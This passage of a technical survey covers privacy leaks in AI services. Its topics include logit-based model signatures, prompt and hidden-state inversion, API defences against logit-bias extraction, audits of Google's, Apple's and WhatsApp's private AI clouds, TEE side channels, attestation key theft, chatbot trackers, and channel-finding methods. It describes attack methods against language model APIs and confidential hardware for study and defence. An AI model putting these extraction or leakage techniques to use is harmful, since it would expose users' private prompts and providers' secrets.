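The same structure can help customers check which model they are getting. Every model's logits lie in the d-dimensional space set by its own W, and two models are very unlikely to have the same space, so Finlayson and colleagues proposed using it as a signature. If a model's probabilities change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has updated the last layer. The test needs enough logprobs to reconstruct the space, but no access to the parameters. A forger with the same access can copy the signature by inventing scores that lie in that space.

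In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe a signature that is harder to copy than their earlier one. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a multidimensional ellipse. Anyone who has the parameters of a model's ellipse can use one complete list of logprobs to check whether an output lies on it, without the prompt or the rest of the model. In tests with four open models, the right model was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude.

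An attacker using the known method to forge this signature must first find the ellipse, which takes about d(d + 3)/2 complete outputs from a model of width d. That is 5 for the toy model and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost about $150,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that fitting the ellipse of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but they extrapolated this from tests with at most 256 dimensions. A faster algorithm could make forgery practical.

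A third signature uses only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that finding a last layer that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no method is known or expected to solve every case efficiently. As they acknowledge, the proof does not show that typical cases are hard, so it is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

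To check a ranking, someone needs the suspected model's last layer and a long enough list of top tokens. Distinguishing one open model from a version with further training took the top 2,481 tokens, so a list of 20 would be far too short. A single training step that changed no parameter by more than about 0.0001 completely altered the signature. The signature can help prove that leaked parameters are genuine, but a company that had copied a model could remove it with a little extra training.

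### Hidden states as a copy of the text

Some systems pass hidden states, the model's internal vectors for each token, between machines or store them for later use. An operator might promise to delete users' text but keep the hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that deleting only the text would give users very little protection.

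They proved that, for a standard language model with randomly chosen starting parameters, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final hidden state, even after training. Their algorithm, SipIt, then recovers the text:

1. Try each possible first token, compute its hidden state and keep the token that matches the stored one.
2. Add each possible second token to the first, and again keep the match.
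3. Continue to the end of the text.

The work grows with the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, as it does when guessing through a shared cache. The attacker needs a copy of the model and the hidden states at every position in one layer, and a customer who receives ordinary answers has neither.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, as the early proofs of differential privacy did. Rounding a model's parameters to save memory could in principle give two prompts the same final state, although billions of comparisons on six models found no such case. The proof shows that the final state identifies the prompt, but not that anyone can efficiently recover the prompt from that state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up, also treats this computation as the main difficulty. An operator that promises to delete prompts should therefore delete stored hidden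 states too.

### Defences and their costs

Most defences against extraction make the API less useful.

| Defence | Effect on attackers | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding logprobs | Hides fine detail, but a logit bias can reveal it again | Less precise comparisons between answers |
| Returning only the top few | Weak if a logit bias can push any token into the list | No scores for unlikely answers |
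| Adding noise to logits | Enough noise stops extraction | Less reliable scores |
| Forbidding logprobs and logit bias in the same request | Makes extraction about ten times as expensive | No scores while steering the output |
| Removing logit bias | Blocked all methods known in 2024 for recovering the full list of scores | No control over individual words |
| Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops the 2024 attack but reveals the order of tokens | Can block words but not encourage them |
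| Redesigning the last layer | Removes the low-rank leak | A new or slower model |

Rounding the output probabilities is a weak defense on its own because the attacker can raise a token's bias in tiny steps and see when the rounded value changes. The attacker can also average out random noise that is redrawn for every request, as with Kocher's random delays.

Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting how many biased requests customers could make for any one prompt. To enforce the limit across accounts, the provider would have to pool all customers' requests, which could create a leak like Blacklight's.

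Removing one field often fails to hide a model's scores because another field depends on them. Suppose a service stops returning logprobs but keeps the logit bias. A customer can raise the bias on "milk" until the model chooses it over "tea", and the smallest bias that works equals the gap between their logits. The best version of this search took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when logprobs were available. This is about 15 times as many, but still feasible for a small model.

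Letting customers ban tokens also leaks information about the model. If a customer bans the model's first choice, the model gives its second, and repeating this reveals the whole ranking. Finlayson and colleagues found that enough complete rankings reveal the width and an approximate copy of the last layer. However, each complete ranking of their test model's 50,304 tokens would take about that many requests. One of their tests used 65,536 rankings, which would take about 3.3 billion requests for a model with only 70 million parameters. Limiting the length of the ban list would stop the attack, since the top few hundred tokens reveal too little about the layer.

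Protecting the prompt is harder than protecting the last layer, and returning only a short list of probabilities may not be enough. Morris and colleagues found that their inverter did badly unless it had nearly all the probabilities, but they had trained it on complete lists, and an attacker could adapt it to shorter ones. In tests on small open models, *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) found that 0.2 percent of the logits were almost as useful for recovering the input as all of them, and that recovery was sometimes possible with none.

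The text a model returns also carries information about the prompt, so Morris and colleagues were too optimistic when they suggested that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and always choose the most likely token. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, a method that used only text answers recovered 21 percent of prompts to Llama 2's chat version exactly. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a method that also works from text but assumes that the attacker has the model's parameters. This assumption is realistic when a company, such as DeepSeek, publishes its models and also runs them as a service.

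Encryption does not always keep returned text secret either. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) highlighted August research that recovered encrypted reasoning text Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had returned to customers.

A promise to keep a prompt secret would have to cover everything a customer can learn by combining the available settings over many requests, including from the answers. No provider can promise complete secrecy while the prompt still affects the answers, so developers should keep passwords and personal data out of system prompts.

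## What private cloud AI services promise and leave out

Some phone features need a larger model than a phone can run, but use data that people would hesitate to send to a company's servers, such as private messages or the contents of the screen. Apple, Google and Meta have built cloud services for such features and promise that even the company running the service cannot see the data. All three services now use confidential computing, which stops an operator from reading a program's memory but leaves much of the program's behaviour visible.

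### The wording of the promises

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". The service runs Gemini models on Google's own chips and its other software on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's form of confidential computing. Relays run by other companies hide users' internet addresses, which Google says makes it "computationally infeasible" to pick out one person's data. The paper also describes protections against insiders acting alone or together, and against stray copies of data in logs and crash reports, but it does not mention side channels.

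Apple launched Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024 and extended it to Google's data centres in 2026, using Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the original five requirements: the servers retain nothing after a request, technical controls enforce the guarantees, nobody has privileged access to a running machine, an attacker cannot single out a user, and outsiders can inspect the software. Apple mentions side channels and says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop them.

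WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot normally read them. Optional AI features such as message summaries need readable text, which WhatsApp's Private Processing handles inside AMD and Nvidia hardware. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, the security company that audited the system, the promise is that not even Meta can access the messages or learn meaningful information about them.

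| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | User data in requests | User data, and who sent each request | Messages sent for AI processing |
| Attacker | Anyone with privileged access to the servers | Insiders, and Google itself | Meta |
| Observations covered | Direct access, and side channels in general terms | Memory, logs, crash reports and internet addresses | Anything that reveals "meaningful information" |
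| Gaps | No limit on how much a side channel may reveal | Message lengths and timing | No definition of "meaningful"; AMD's design does not fully cover physical attacks |

None of these promises sets a numerical limit on leakage, as differential privacy does with ε. WhatsApp's wording could cover lengths and delays, but an auditor could not test it without knowing how much information counts as meaningful.

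### What Google's auditors concluded

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

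Google could still read users' data because a central system, Borg Prime, decides which servers are genuine. Google could have it approve a modified server that copies the data. Google also designs the chips that run the models, and those chips must process readable text. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but a modern model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. The review therefore supports a promise that a rogue administrator cannot read users' data, but it does not support the words "including Google", which extend that promise to the company itself.

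The review also had gaps. It excluded the AMD platform, whose isolation the rest of the system depends on, and the phone apps that send the data. To check that crashes did not expose data, the consultants watched on a shared screen as Google deliberately crashed three programs. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other internal services only lightly. At the time, outsiders could check which software was running only if Google gave them access to its internal systems.

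### Linking a request to a user by timing

The consultants' main privacy concern was a timing channel in the relay system. The system separates a user's identity from the request as follows:

1. The phone proves to one of Google's servers that it is a genuine device. The server signs a token without seeing it, so it cannot recognise the token later.
2. The phone sends the token and its encrypted request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay sees the phone's address but cannot read the request.
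3. Google's model servers receive the request without the address.

Google can still record when each phone asks for a token and when each request arrives. If only one person is using the service, these times are enough to link that person to the request. Unusual habits, such as uploading large documents or always sending two requests together, also make a user easier to identify.

Anderson and colleagues rated this channel's exploitability as low but its overall risk as medium. An attacker would need access to the right parts of the network and would have to pick out one user among many. A lone insider might still manage this, probably without being noticed. Google called the risk theoretical because requests from many simultaneous users add noise, but the consultants understood that Google was developing a fix.

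Google's argument is stronger for a single request than for a series. Suppose the service has ten million users, and 1,000 of them connect at a time that fits a particular request. An attacker who picks one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But if a name in the text shows that the same person sent a second request, the attacker can look for users whose connection times fit both. If people connect independently and the second request also fits about 1,000 users, on average only about 0.1 users other than the sender will fit both requests, so the sender will usually be the only one left. This attack requires reading the requests, which the hardware should prevent, but Google presents the relay as protection even if every other defence fails.

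Anderson and colleagues also found that the service did not pad its encrypted messages, so an observer could learn the length of each request and answer. They thought this channel generally could not be exploited on its own, but they recommended padding for especially sensitive uses.

### Software that attestation did not cover

Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Several let an attacker pass attestation while breaking the privacy promise.

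WhatsApp's system loaded some configuration settings after the hardware had fingerprinted the software. An insider at Meta could have used one of these settings to load a program that copied every message, and users' phones would still have received the correct fingerprint. The fingerprint also left out the tables that list attached devices for the operating system. A hostile operator could have used these tables to describe a fake device with access to protected memory.

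The signed evidence included nothing unique to the current connection, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have copied its evidence and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta restricted the settings, added a check on the device tables, and tied each piece of evidence to a random number from the user's connection. By launch it had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to address the other eight, which were minor, and gave reasons for each. The flaws were ordinary security flaws, not side channels, but they have a similar cause. Attestation covers only the inputs its designers include in the fingerprint, just as a privacy proof covers only the observations on its list.

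### What the operator of an AMD machine can record

Even with perfect attestation, a confidential virtual machine (a protected program together with its own operating system) runs on a host that the operator controls. AMD, Intel and Arm exclude leaks through memory pages and processor caches from their guarantees, so app developers have to deal with these leaks. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that records what such a host can observe on AMD machines.

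| Observation | How the host makes it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of memory in use | Blocks access to a page and waits for the program to need it | 4 kilobytes |
| Cache activity | Fills part of the shared cache and checks what the program displaces | 64 bytes |
| Changes to encrypted memory | Compares the encrypted data before and after a step | 16 bytes |
| Processor counters | Reads the number of instructions and branches | Totals for each page of code that runs |

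The host can learn from encrypted memory because AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled bytes. AMD's newer Zen 5 processors have features to hide these bytes and the counters, but KVM, the standard Linux software for running virtual machines, did not support them when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

In a talk about *SNPeek*, Moghimi describes a program that counts website visits and adds noise to the totals. The operator submits many fake visits to "normal.com", then the victim's real entry. If the victim also visited normal.com, the program updates an existing count, but if the victim visited "embarrassing.com", it creates a new count elsewhere in memory. The host can see the difference before the program adds any noise.

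Zhang and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in TensorFlow Federated, which Google has used to find common entries in private data from phones. The attack requires the operator to insert fake users and route the victim's data to a machine under observation. An independent gateway would make that routing harder. The project's maintainers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection.

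A program that leaks data deliberately can do so much faster. One Google system let advertising companies run their own programs on protected data. A page of memory contains 256 blocks of 16 bytes, so a hostile program can send the host a byte by changing the block whose number matches the byte's value. To send the letter S, which is encoded as 83, it changes block 83. Zhang and colleagues measured this covert channel at 497 kilobits per second or more, enough to send a megabyte in about 16 seconds.

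Intel's TDX, which Apple now uses, also exposes patterns of memory and cache use. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) analyse these leaks in *TDXRay* and note that most deployments exclude them from their threat models.

### Message lengths and memory use at Google

In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), four Google employees, looked for side channels in the company's platform for collecting statistics from phones. Phones send encrypted data to several confidential virtual machines, each of which counts part of it. Another machine combines the counts and adds noise to make the result differentially private. A separate service releases decryption keys only to approved programs, and can enforce a rule such as ε ≤ 1.

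A hypothetical insider could get around this guarantee by measuring the encrypted messages between machines. Suppose the platform counts which apps people use on which kind of phone, and the insider wants to know whether a certain Reddit user has an Android phone or an iPhone.

1. The insider adds fake users who all have Android phones, including one who uses Reddit.
2. The machine adds the target's entry and sends its partial counts to the combining machine.
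3. If the target has an Android phone, the entry adds to an existing row and the message is 190 bytes long. If the target has an iPhone, the machine needs a new row and the message is 217 bytes long.

The differentially private noise does not hide the message length, because the combining machine adds the noise later. The length therefore breaks the guarantee, as the clinic's timed query did. Bell-Clark and colleagues obtained these lengths by testing an early version of the code, not by attacking the live service.

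Their fix adds random padding. If v is the true length and Δ is the most that one person can change it, the padded length is

v + max(0, τ + η), where τ = Δ + (Δ/ε) · ln(1/(2δ))

and η is Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε. The constant τ is there because padding cannot be negative. If Δ were 27 bytes, for example, then ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ would require about 257 bytes of padding on average. This would more than double a 190-byte message but would matter much less for a long one. In Google's tests, the relative cost halved each time the number of groups doubled. A promise of ε ≤ 1 has to cover both the padding and the published counts.

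Memory use can reveal the same kind of information. The program keeps its counts in a hash table, which requests more memory when the number of distinct entries reaches fixed thresholds. An insider can use fake users to fill the table to just below a threshold. If the target's entry is new, the table grows and causes a burst of page faults visible to the host. Page faults occur when a program accesses memory that the system has not yet set up for it. Bell-Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard C++ hash table containing about 712,700 distinct entries.

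The proposed fix hides when the table grows by adding noise to both the size limit and the running count. One person's entry can shift the count in only one direction, so the noise on the count can be half as large as in the standard method. The program also lowers the limit so that the table always grows before it is full. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the limit drops by about 42 entries on average, which is trivial for a table of this size.

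Google has added the padding to its open-source library, but the new way of growing tables is only a proposal. Both defences are for one type of query, which adds up values by group. Bell-Clark and colleagues list four other channels as open research:

- when machines send messages to each other;
- which data a program reads and writes;
- which code it runs;
- which stored data changes.

SNPeek can record the last three. Oblivious RAM, a method that disguises which data a program accesses, could help, though it would slow the program and use more memory. But Zhang and colleagues found that even a constant-time version could leak on AMD machines through changes in encrypted memory. A repaired guarantee for Google's platform could therefore cover the published counts and message lengths, but not yet everything an insider who controls the host can observe.

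### Reducing reliance on the hardware

Apple limits who can control the host. Its design lets outsiders inspect all the software on the machine, including the host's operating system, and gives nobody privileged access to it. An insider would have to get past these controls before running a tool like SNPeek, but the leaks would still exist for anyone who did. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a preview in summer 2026, so early users did not have all of them.

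Google has added a cryptographic layer to some of its statistics. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels in confidential computing. In their system, phones encrypt data in a form that the server can add up without decrypting any individual contribution. Small groups of phones then help the server decrypt the total, with noise added. Individual data never appears unencrypted in the server's memory, so observing that memory cannot reveal it. However, this works only for combined statistics, and a model that summarises someone's messages still has to process the readable text.

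### Forging attestations with a memory probe

Someone with physical access to a server can do more than the host's software can. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

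They used it to steal a key that Intel's hardware relies on to vouch for attestations:

1. While signing, Intel's protected program looks up entries in a table, and pieces of a secret number determine which entries it reads.
2. The contents of the table are public. Intel's encryption, like AMD's, always gives the same result for the same data at the same address, so the attackers can work out what each entry looks like when encrypted.
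3. They force the program to read the table from memory and match each encrypted read to an entry. This gives them the secret number, and from that they can calculate the key.

The server was up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false evidence that any program on any computer had Intel's protection.

The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs, which relies on a confidential virtual machine to provide evidence about the rest of the computer. Nvidia's processors were not themselves flawed in this case. Chuang and colleagues presented genuine Nvidia evidence from a different machine as their own, so a language model service passed the check while running without protection. They also extracted signing keys from constant-time code on AMD's Zen 5 processors, because AMD's new feature hides encrypted memory from the host's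 software but not from a probe.

SecurityWeek reported that two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers with DDR5.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

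Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for customers who trust a cloud company to guard its buildings but do not trust its administrators with their data. It makes little sense for blockchain networks, where strangers can join with servers in their own homes and attestation is the only evidence that their servers can be trusted. It also fits poorly with a promise that not even the operator can see the data, since the operator owns the building.

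Google relies on data centre security and says its machines resist physical extraction of data. Meta limits which processors WhatsApp trusts. Apple keeps a public record of approved hardware. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestation backed by at least two independent vendors, so one stolen Intel key should not be enough to impersonate an Apple server.

Attackers can sometimes steal attestation secrets without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older line of server processors.

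### Trackers on the chat page

Hardware protection on a server does not keep prompts private if the web page where people type them also sends them to an advertising company. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbots, 25 general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Both totals count iAsk twice, once as a study tool and once as a companion for emotional support.

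Most leaks came from standard tracking scripts, which report the title of each page a user opens. A chatbot often generates a title from the user's first message and uses it as the page title, so these scripts report what the conversation is about. All nine general-purpose platforms that Bekos and colleagues examined in detail leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier chat. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's web address, which the trackers also collected. On two platforms, Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay visitors' sessions, read the prompt from the text box before the chat had a title.

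Of the 21 services that leaked titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and 15 sent both to the same company. Some hashed the address first, but this offers little protection against a company that already knows the address, since it can compute the same hash and match it. The leaked test messages included one about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and others about a user's immigration status.

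Bekos and colleagues ran the audit in May 2026, using free accounts in the eastern United States and accepting all cookies. The audit does not cover users who refuse tracking, pay for an account or use a phone app. They found no such leak on some platforms, including Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

Several of the leaking platforms promised in their privacy policies not to sell or share user data for targeted advertising. They described trackers as collecting page views and clicks, but did not mention that a page view could include the subject of a private conversation. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues contacted it. Giving every chat the same page title would stop many of these leaks, but scripts like Clarity would still read the text on the page.

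## Methods for finding unlisted channels

Researchers found most of the leaks described so far by suspecting that a particular observation, such as a delay or a page title, revealed information, and then testing it. A provider that wants to publish an accurate guarantee needs to search more systematically. Designers of secure operating systems developed the first methods for doing this, and later methods cover compiled programs, processors and phones. In all of them, someone has to choose which resources, inputs or measurements to include.

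### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) organizes the search for channels in a table. The analyst starts from a description of the system, which can be plain English, a formal specification or source code.

1. Make a row for every attribute of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and a column for every operation.
2. Mark each cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.
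3. Add indirect reads. If one operation reads an attribute, and a second operation modifies that attribute after consulting another one, the first operation indirectly reads the other one too. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
4. Examine every row that contains both an R and an M. The row is harmless if the two programs may communicate anyway, if the information is useless, or if the sender and receiver are the same program. Otherwise it is a potential channel, and the analyst looks for a sequence of steps that would exploit it.

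Kemmerer's example is a small system in which a program can lock a file for writing only if nobody has it open for reading. A program with permission to read the file opens it to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. A second program, which has permission only to write to the file, tries to lock it and learns the bit from whether the lock succeeds. On a real secure network device, the method revealed channels that could carry up to 5,000 bits a second, and the designers blocked or slowed them.

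Kemmerer acknowledged that the method does not guarantee that an analyst will find every channel. A vague description produces an incomplete matrix. When he wrote the example as a formal specification, it included an attribute that the English version had left out. The gap was larger in a later analysis of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. For one file-system variable, a matrix based on the reference manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that an automated analysis found in the source code.

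The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, required developers seeking a B2 security rating to search for covert storage channels, in which one program changes stored data and another detects the change. Developers could search the manuals and design documents for these channels without examining the source code or hardware. A B3 rating also required a search for covert timing channels, and A1, the highest rating, required formal methods.

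### A matrix for a language model server

A matrix for a server that runs a language model could start with four rows. This simplified version lists people and programs instead of operations.

| Shared resource | Who can alter it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache: which openings it holds | Any customer who sends a prompt | Customers who share the cache, through the time to first token |
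| Batch scheduler: how many requests are waiting, and in what order | Any customer who sends a request | Any customer with a request in progress, through its delay |
| Network stream: packet sizes and times | The user, whose prompt shapes the answer | Anyone on the network path |
| GPU memory: how much is free and which parts are busy | Any program running on the GPU | Other programs on the same GPU, and the operator |

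In each row, one party can alter the resource and another can observe it, so every row needs analysis. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, lists an attack that exploited the resource in the last row. A spy program on the victim's Nvidia GPU monitored memory allocation and inferred which websites the victim was visiting, with about 90 percent accuracy.

Including indirect reads reveals less obvious channels. SGLang's scheduler can use the KV cache to decide which request to process next, so anyone who can see the order of the answers can learn about the cache. PromptPeek works this way. The cache also affects the delay before the first packet of an answer, so an eavesdropper might learn that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening as the user's. This possible channel still needs to be tested.

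The matrix has no row for power draw, so it would miss the attack that read power across GPU partitions. It also has no row for the main processor's cache, which the attack on laptops used to recover answers. An analyst could add rows from the list of host observations that Google's researchers compiled for SNPeek, but the method would not prompt this. Kemmerer also assumed a single processor that runs one program at a time, whereas a GPU server handles many requests at once, and those requests can slow each other down mid-operation.

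### Information-flow proofs

A proof can cover every possible sequence of requests to a modelled system. The standard property is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Suppose Alice and Bob share a server. Let w be any sequence of requests that ends with one from Bob, and let w∖A be the same sequence without Alice's requests. Alice does not interfere with Bob if, for every w,

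Bob(w) = Bob(w∖A),

where Bob(w) is what Bob observes after the last request. Analysts don't have to examine every sequence separately. Goguen and Meseguer later proved that it is enough to check that no single request from Alice can change the system in a way Bob could ever notice.

Whether the equation holds depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose Alice sends a long contract, then Bob sends the same one and gets a faster answer because the server reuses the KV cache from Alice's request. The equation can hold if Bob(w) is only the text of the answer and the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, but it fails for the same server if Bob(w) includes the delay.

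Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the design of a real system, Honeywell's Secure Ada Target, and compared their strengths and weaknesses. Other analysts used flow analysis, which finds every way one variable can influence another in the specification it examines but can raise many false alarms. On SCOMP, another Honeywell system, a flow tool reported 68 possible violations, of which 14 were real channels. On a program of about twenty lines, another tool reported 117, of which only one was real. Millen (1987) considered such techniques successful at finding covert channels but still imperfect.

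Modern proofs can cover real software, but they still depend on the formal model of the system. In 2013, researchers proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel, prevents information from passing between isolated programs through stored data, but the proof excludes timing channels.

In machine learning, proofs about running time cover some differentially private programs on idealised machines, including the decision trees that Kirschte and colleagues trained, but not a complete language model server with GPUs. Strict noninterference is impossible for such a server if customers share a queue and can time their answers, because one customer's request can always delay another's. The operator would have to separate the customers' queues or guarantee only a limit on the leak, as timing privacy does.

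### Comparing a program's traces

A proof about source code may not hold for the program that runs, because a compiler can turn careful code into instructions that leak. Wichelmann, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *MicroWalk*, therefore tested the compiled program. Their tool, Microwalk, works as follows:

1. Run the program on many different secret inputs, such as random encryption keys.
2. Record every branch it takes and every memory address it reads or writes.
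3. Convert the addresses to relative positions, since the operating system may load the program in a different place each time.
4. Compare the records. If they are all identical, these inputs reveal nothing through branches or addresses. If they differ, find the instructions responsible.

Microwalk also calculates how much each instruction reveals. With N equally likely inputs, and n_x of them producing the same record as input x, the leak in bits is

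I = (1/N) · Σ log₂(N / n_x),

where the sum runs over all the inputs. Suppose there are eight inputs, and an instruction reads one address for four of them and another address for the rest. Each n_x is 4, so the instruction leaks 1 bit. If every input leads to a different address, it leaks 3 bits, enough to identify the input.

Wichelmann and colleagues ran the tool on 15 cryptographic routines from Intel and Microsoft libraries, without needing the source code. It analyzed 112 million instructions in about 105 minutes of processor time and found previously unknown leaks in code that the companies had hardened against this kind of attack.

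Identical records are weaker evidence than a proof because the test covers only the inputs tried. When Kirschte and colleagues used Microwalk on their private training program, adding more inputs reached no new code. But the same code can behave differently with different numbers. If 3 percent of inputs caused a program to read an unusual address, a test of 100 random inputs would miss it about 5 percent of the time. Microwalk also reports only the kinds of event its users choose to record.

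Microwalk should flag some leaks in language models, such as those from the table lookup that turns token numbers into text and from any program that skips inactive neurons on the main processor.

Comparing traces is harder for a whole model. A large model performs billions of operations for each token, usually mostly on a GPU. According to *Microwalk-CI* (2022), which adapted Microwalk to JavaScript, the original tool could record only ordinary compiled programs, using software from Intel. Owl, a research tool presented in 2024, extended trace comparison to Nvidia GPUs. Its developers reported hundreds of leaks in software that included PyTorch, the machine learning library. Many differences between traces may be harmless, though, since a longer prompt takes more steps to process.

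### Contracts between software and hardware

Identical traces protect a secret only if the processor leaks nothing beyond the events they record. In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and three colleagues proposed stating this assumption as a leakage contract, which lists what a processor may leak about each instruction. A simple contract for constant-time code might allow the processor to leak which instructions run and which memory addresses they access, but not the values they process.

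Let C(p, a) be the information that the contract allows program p to reveal on input a, and H(p, a) what an attacker can measure on the real chip. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all inputs a and b,

C(p, a) = C(p, b) implies H(p, a) = H(p, b),

provided both runs start with the hardware in the same state. Programmers then have to show that C does not depend on the secret, and the chip's designers have to show that H reveals nothing more than C.

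Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, violates the simple contract. To save time, processors predict which way a program will branch and start running the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but this work can leave traces in the cache. A program may therefore leak a secret through instructions that, according to the contract, it never ran.

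Revizor, which Oleksii Oleksenko and three colleagues presented in 2022, searches for such violations by fuzzing, which means testing with large numbers of random cases:

1. Generate a short random program and many inputs for it.
2. Run the program in a simulator that records what the contract allows it to reveal, and group the inputs that give identical records.
3. Run it on the real processor and record which parts of the cache it disturbs.
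4. Look for two inputs in the same group that disturb the cache differently. Such a pair violates the contract.

Revizor rediscovered Spectre and other known kinds of processor flaw and found new variants. It does not need the chip's secret design, but it can find only violations that affect its measurements. For example, a leak through power draw would not show up in cache measurements. Random programs may also never produce the rare combination of instructions that triggers a flaw.

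The approach matters for machine learning because neural networks do a lot of arithmetic. If the attacker can measure time, the Intel multiplication that slows down for numbers very close to zero violates a contract that treats values as hidden. Either the contract must list those values as exposed or programmers must avoid the instruction, as Kirschte and colleagues did. Revizor's developers built it for x86 processors, the kind in most servers and many laptops. Building an equivalent for GPUs would be harder because Nvidia publishes little about the instructions its chips run.

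### Language models that propose channels

People still have to choose the rows of a matrix and the measurements for a fuzzer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave part of this work to language models in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*. Their system, SCAgent, searches for ways an ordinary iPhone app can find out what the user is doing in other apps. The hypothetical attacker's app poses as an audio player so it can run in the background, and it asks for no permission that needs the user's consent.

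The search is a loop between two roles, both played by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the main experiment:

1. A proposer reads Apple's documentation and the list of known channels, then suggests ten more.
2. A verifier rejects any suggestion that contradicts the documentation or that an ordinary background app could not measure.
3. The system takes a few measurements of each remaining candidate. It keeps those that identify the user's activity at least twice as accurately as guessing.
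4. The proposer learns why the others failed and tries again. The search stops when fewer than two suggestions in a batch of ten survive.

SCAgent accepted 39 of 80 suggestions. Xu and colleagues call these 39 measurement primitives, meaning specific ways to read or time something. No earlier study had reported them for iOS. They use 24 system interfaces, and several could measure the same underlying activity, so 39 is not a count of independent leaks. At the reported prices, the eight batches cost about $1.76 in model fees.

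The verifier rejected 41 suggestions, of which 30 revealed too little, 10 were impossible because of Apple's restrictions on apps, and 1 was a duplicate. Without these checks, half the list would have been wrong or useless.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the new channels could replace the old ones. For each of 100 popular apps and 100 websites, they recorded 50 launches or visits, using 40 to train a classifier and 10 to test it.

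| Channels available to the attacker | Correct app | Correct website |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.1 percent | 96.7 percent |
| Only those that earlier studies had not reported | 95.0 percent | 90.1 percent |

If Apple had blocked every previously reported channel, the attacker's error rate for apps would have risen only from 1.9 to 5 percent. Free disk space, which changes as apps and websites save temporary files, was enough on its own to identify the right app 93.1 percent of the time, so blocking the other 38 primitives would have done little against this attack.

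The new channels were no better than the old ones, however. With new channels alone, SCAgent identified slightly more apps than the best earlier attack, which identified 94.1 percent but used a weaker classifier. With SCAgent's classifier, the channels from earlier studies identified almost 98 percent. The result shows that an attacker can switch to other channels when known ones are patched, so patching only the channels on a list is a poor defence.

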